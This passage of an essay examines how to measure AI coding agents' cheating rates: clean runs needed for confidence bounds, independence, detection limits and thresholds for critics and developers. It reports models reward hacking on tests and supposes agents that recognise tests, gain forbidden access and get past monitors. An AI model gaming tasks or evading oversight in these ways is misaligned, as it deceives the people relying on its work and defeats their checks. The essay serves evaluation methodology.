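With no cheating in *n* runs, we can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/*n*. The exact formula gives these numbers:

| Rate to rule out | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

The developer in our example has to show a rate below 0.1%, which takes about 3,000 clean runs at 95% confidence. That confidence level means that an agent with a true rate of 0.1% or more would produce such a clean record at most one time in twenty. It doesn't mean that the agent has a 95% chance of being good enough.

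The developer has to fix the number of runs in advance and report every attempt, because an agent that cheats in exactly 0.1% of runs has a 64% chance of producing at least one clean record if the developer repeats the whole test twenty times. The developer also can't discard a run in which the agent cheats. With one such run, the upper bound on the cheating rate is about 4.7/*n*, so the developer would need about 4,700 runs to keep the bound at 0.1%.

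The calculation also depends on assumptions that are often false.

The runs have to be independent. Suppose the developer runs each of 25 scenarios 120 times, for a total of 3,000 runs. If each scenario either always leads the agent to cheat or never does, the repetitions add no information, so the developer has only 25 observations and the bound is 3/25, or 12%.

The test tasks also have to resemble the agent's real work. In METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), OpenAI's o3 cheated in only 0.7% of runs on one set of tasks, but in every run of one task from another set. An average can hide such a task. If a model cheats in 20% of runs of one scenario and never in the other 24, its average over the 25 scenarios is 0.8%, the same as GPT-6.2 Astra's. A company that uses the model mainly for that one scenario should expect a rate closer to 20%. Testing the agent on a different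 set of tasks, such as Thaman's multi-step tasks, would help show whether a low rate carries over.

Finally, testers need a way to detect cheating. METR found far more cases when it read every run of certain tasks than when it read only the runs with suspiciously high scores, because many attempts to cheat had failed. The AI Security Institute used a language model to search its records and treats its figures as lower bounds, since the model may miss cases. NIST likewise presents its counts as what its tool detected. If a monitor catches only 60% of cheating, ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes about 5,000 runs with no detected cheating instead of 3,000. Better detection doesn't help if the agent recognises the test and behaves differently in real use.

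Whether 0.1% is low enough is a separate question. TechRadar quotes Gray Swan's view that the rate to aim for is "very close to 0%", because agents have chances to cheat many times a day. A company that gives its agents 10,000 tasks a day would see about 80 cases of cheating a day at 0.8%, and 10 at 0.1%. The critic and the developer should choose the threshold with this volume of use in mind.

### Judging the repaired system

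Suppose the developer's agent passes. The critic may now feel that it isn't a proper coding agent, and may be right if, for example, the developer stopped the cheating by making the agent ask a person to approve every command.

Under step 6, judges receive the published description of the class and records of several systems, with the test results and any evidence of whether the systems cheated removed. The organisers also include systems whose status nobody disputes, such as Codex and a chess engine, to check that the judges can apply the description. The judges should exclude an agent that needs approval for every command, because it doesn't fit the description. They should keep one that works alone, even if it has learned to report that a task is impossible. The judges have to look at what the system does, much as courts asked what a cigarette or a lawnmower was for.

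The judges may sometimes guess which system was repaired, for example because it admits failure unusually often. The organisers can check this by asking them afterwards to identify it. If they guess much better than chance, their verdicts on the class are less trustworthy.

Sometimes what the critic learns from the tests justifies a narrower claim. The tests might suggest, for instance, that agents start to cheat only after many hours of work. The critic can then publish a new claim about agents that work alone for more than a day, with its own rate and a result that would refute it. But the critic still has to say that the claim about coding agents in general was refuted.

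Step 8 applies the same standard to the developer. Popper pointed out that failing to find something can't refute the claim that it exists, because nobody can search the whole world. Seeing a thousand black ravens doesn't show that there are no white ones, although finding one white raven would show that they exist. "A fix for cheating exists" is a claim of this kind, and it becomes testable if the developer says what the fix is and what it will do. Chemists' early searches for element 72, now called hafnium, failed, but they found it after the physicist Niels Bohr predicted several of its properties.

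A developer who says that closing the loopholes in the training tasks will bring the rate below 0.1% is also making a testable prediction, but the risk stays unresolved until somebody closes them and the agent passes. This is stricter than American product law, under which a feasible design can count even if nobody has sold it. The stricter rule suits AI because developers have often been wrong about whether a fix would carry over to new situations, as Anthropic was when it trained Claude on scenarios close to its blackmail tests.

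On Gray Swan's figures, cheating in at least half of runs is an operational risk of agents, provided that the models with low rates still complete their tasks. Whether cheating in 0.1% of runs is inherent or operational remains unresolved. These conclusions don't help the owner of a model like Gemini 3.8 Flash very much, because OpenAI's ability to build a more honest agent doesn't fix their model.

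### Objections to the rules

Fixing the description of a system's function in advance prevents people from changing it later, but as in the product cases, either side can still choose a slanted description at the start. A critic could define a coding agent as a system that gets its tests to pass by any available means, so that an honest agent does the job badly. If a developer instead defines it as a system that offers help with programming, even an agent that rarely finishes anything does the job well.

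One remedy, as with Cadec's guide, is to take the description from a document written for another purpose, such as the developer's advertising or a customer's contract. Chalmers offers another for when the two sides can't agree on a description: they can call their classes agent₁ and agent₂ and test the claim for both. They may then agree on both results, and buyers can decide which description fits the work they need done. This doesn't settle every dispute, but it stops either side from winning by choosing the name.

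A more serious difficulty is that nobody can measure the rate of a rare catastrophe by sampling. To show with 95% confidence that an agent causes a disaster in fewer than one run in a million, we would need about three million runs without a disaster. A real test might also be fatal, as it might be with superintelligence.

Researchers can sometimes divide the disaster into stages. Suppose an agent has to gain forbidden access, then use it destructively, and then get past a monitor. If 300 clean runs for each stage show that it happens less than 1% of the time once the previous stage has happened, the product of the three bounds is one in a million, after only 900 runs. Each bound has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the combined confidence is at least 85%. But the researchers have to simulate the later stages realistically and think of every route to the disaster, and an agent that was waiting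 for a real opportunity could pass all three tests.

For such risks, "unresolved" may be the only justified verdict for a long time, and it doesn't mean "probably safe". People often have to decide whether to use a system before they know whether a risk is inherent, and how much doubt they should accept depends on what they could lose. They can use the procedure to see which claims have evidence behind them, but they still have to decide for themselves whether to use the system.

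Strict rules might also punish people for learning. Counterexamples often show that a definition was poor, and the teacher in Lakatos's dialogue remarks that people frequently propose definitions only when counterexamples appear. A critic who must announce a defeat after each counterexample may prefer never to define anything. Publishing a threshold of 0.1% may force a critic to withdraw a claim within months, a risk that critics avoid if they say only that agents are untrustworthy.

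This objection seems right about the incentives, but relaxing step 7 would make them worse, because people would then risk even less by making vague claims. It would be better to give people credit for claims precise enough to fail. Lakatos judged a whole series of theories, not just the latest, and he wanted critics to be lenient with young research programmes. We can judge a critic's successive claims about agents the same way. The critic is learning if each new version explains why the last one failed and correctly predicts something further, such as the effect of closing loopholes in training, but readers have good reason to stop waiting for the next version if each one only excludes the latest honest agent.
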